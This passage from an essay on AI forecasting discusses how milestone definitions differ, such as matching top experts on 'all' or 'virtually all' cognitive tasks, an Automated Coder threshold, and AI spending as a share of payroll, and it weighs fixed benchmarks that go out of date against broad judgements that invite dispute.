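Many systems fall clearly on one side, so "useless" is too strong. Given its results at Epoch AI, GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks on any reading of the phrase. But the comparison with spaceships is apt for systems with an uneven profile. Suppose an AI matches the top experts at 95% of cognitive tasks in 2028, at 99% in 2031 and at all of them in 2040. The milestone would then fall in 2040 under "all", and in 2028 or 2031 under "virtually all", depending on the reader. Without "virtually", a single stubborn task could delay the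 milestone, as the Atari game holds up the question on Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition also allows for exceptions, but it sets the threshold at 90% of the useful tasks in each occupation, although someone still has to list the tasks.

The group's own summaries of the milestone also differ. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, defines it by performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. The November post also describes it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. An AI that matched the experts at 97% of tasks might meet the first description but not the second, because an office that depended on the other 3% would still need people.

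Another reader objected to the definition of the Automated Coder because no company has to choose between its engineers and its AI, and either choice might ruin a company whose competitors kept both. The reader added that the harm from losing the engineers would shrink gradually, from catastrophe to serious setback to none, and that the definition doesn't specify a point on that scale. One of the forecasters accepted these weaknesses but replied that every alternative the group had considered seemed worse.

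A third reader suggested watching for when a company's spending on AI reaches some fraction of its payroll. Accountants could check that, but the figure depends on the price of running AI. If that price fell by 90%, a company could replace more of its engineers with AI while spending less on it.

### Fixed tests and broad judgements

Forecasters like fixed tests because outsiders can check the result, but a test can become outdated before the question resolves. A question written in 2020 may stay open for decades, and Sarma and colleagues report that models often reach the maximum score on a leading benchmark within two years of its release. The Loebner contest ended, the SAT papers leaked into the training data, and researchers moved on from Atari games. Editing a question's conditions keeps it usable, but forecasts made in 2022 and 2026 may then concern different events.

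Thresholds that compare AI with top experts, or that depend on what a company would choose, don't go out of date in this way. People in 2035 will still understand what it means for a company to prefer AI researchers to human ones. But they may disagree about whether it has happened, and the companies, which have the best evidence, have an interest in the answer. A panel of judges can settle such disputes only if everyone trusts it.

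A single date of either kind is a poor guide to what progress in formal reasoning implies, because it doesn't show which ability the forecaster is waiting for. Metaculus could ask for a date for each condition as well as for the whole. If forecasters gave 2026 for the programming problems and 2030 for the model car, the second date would clearly not be a forecast of when machines will be able to reason.
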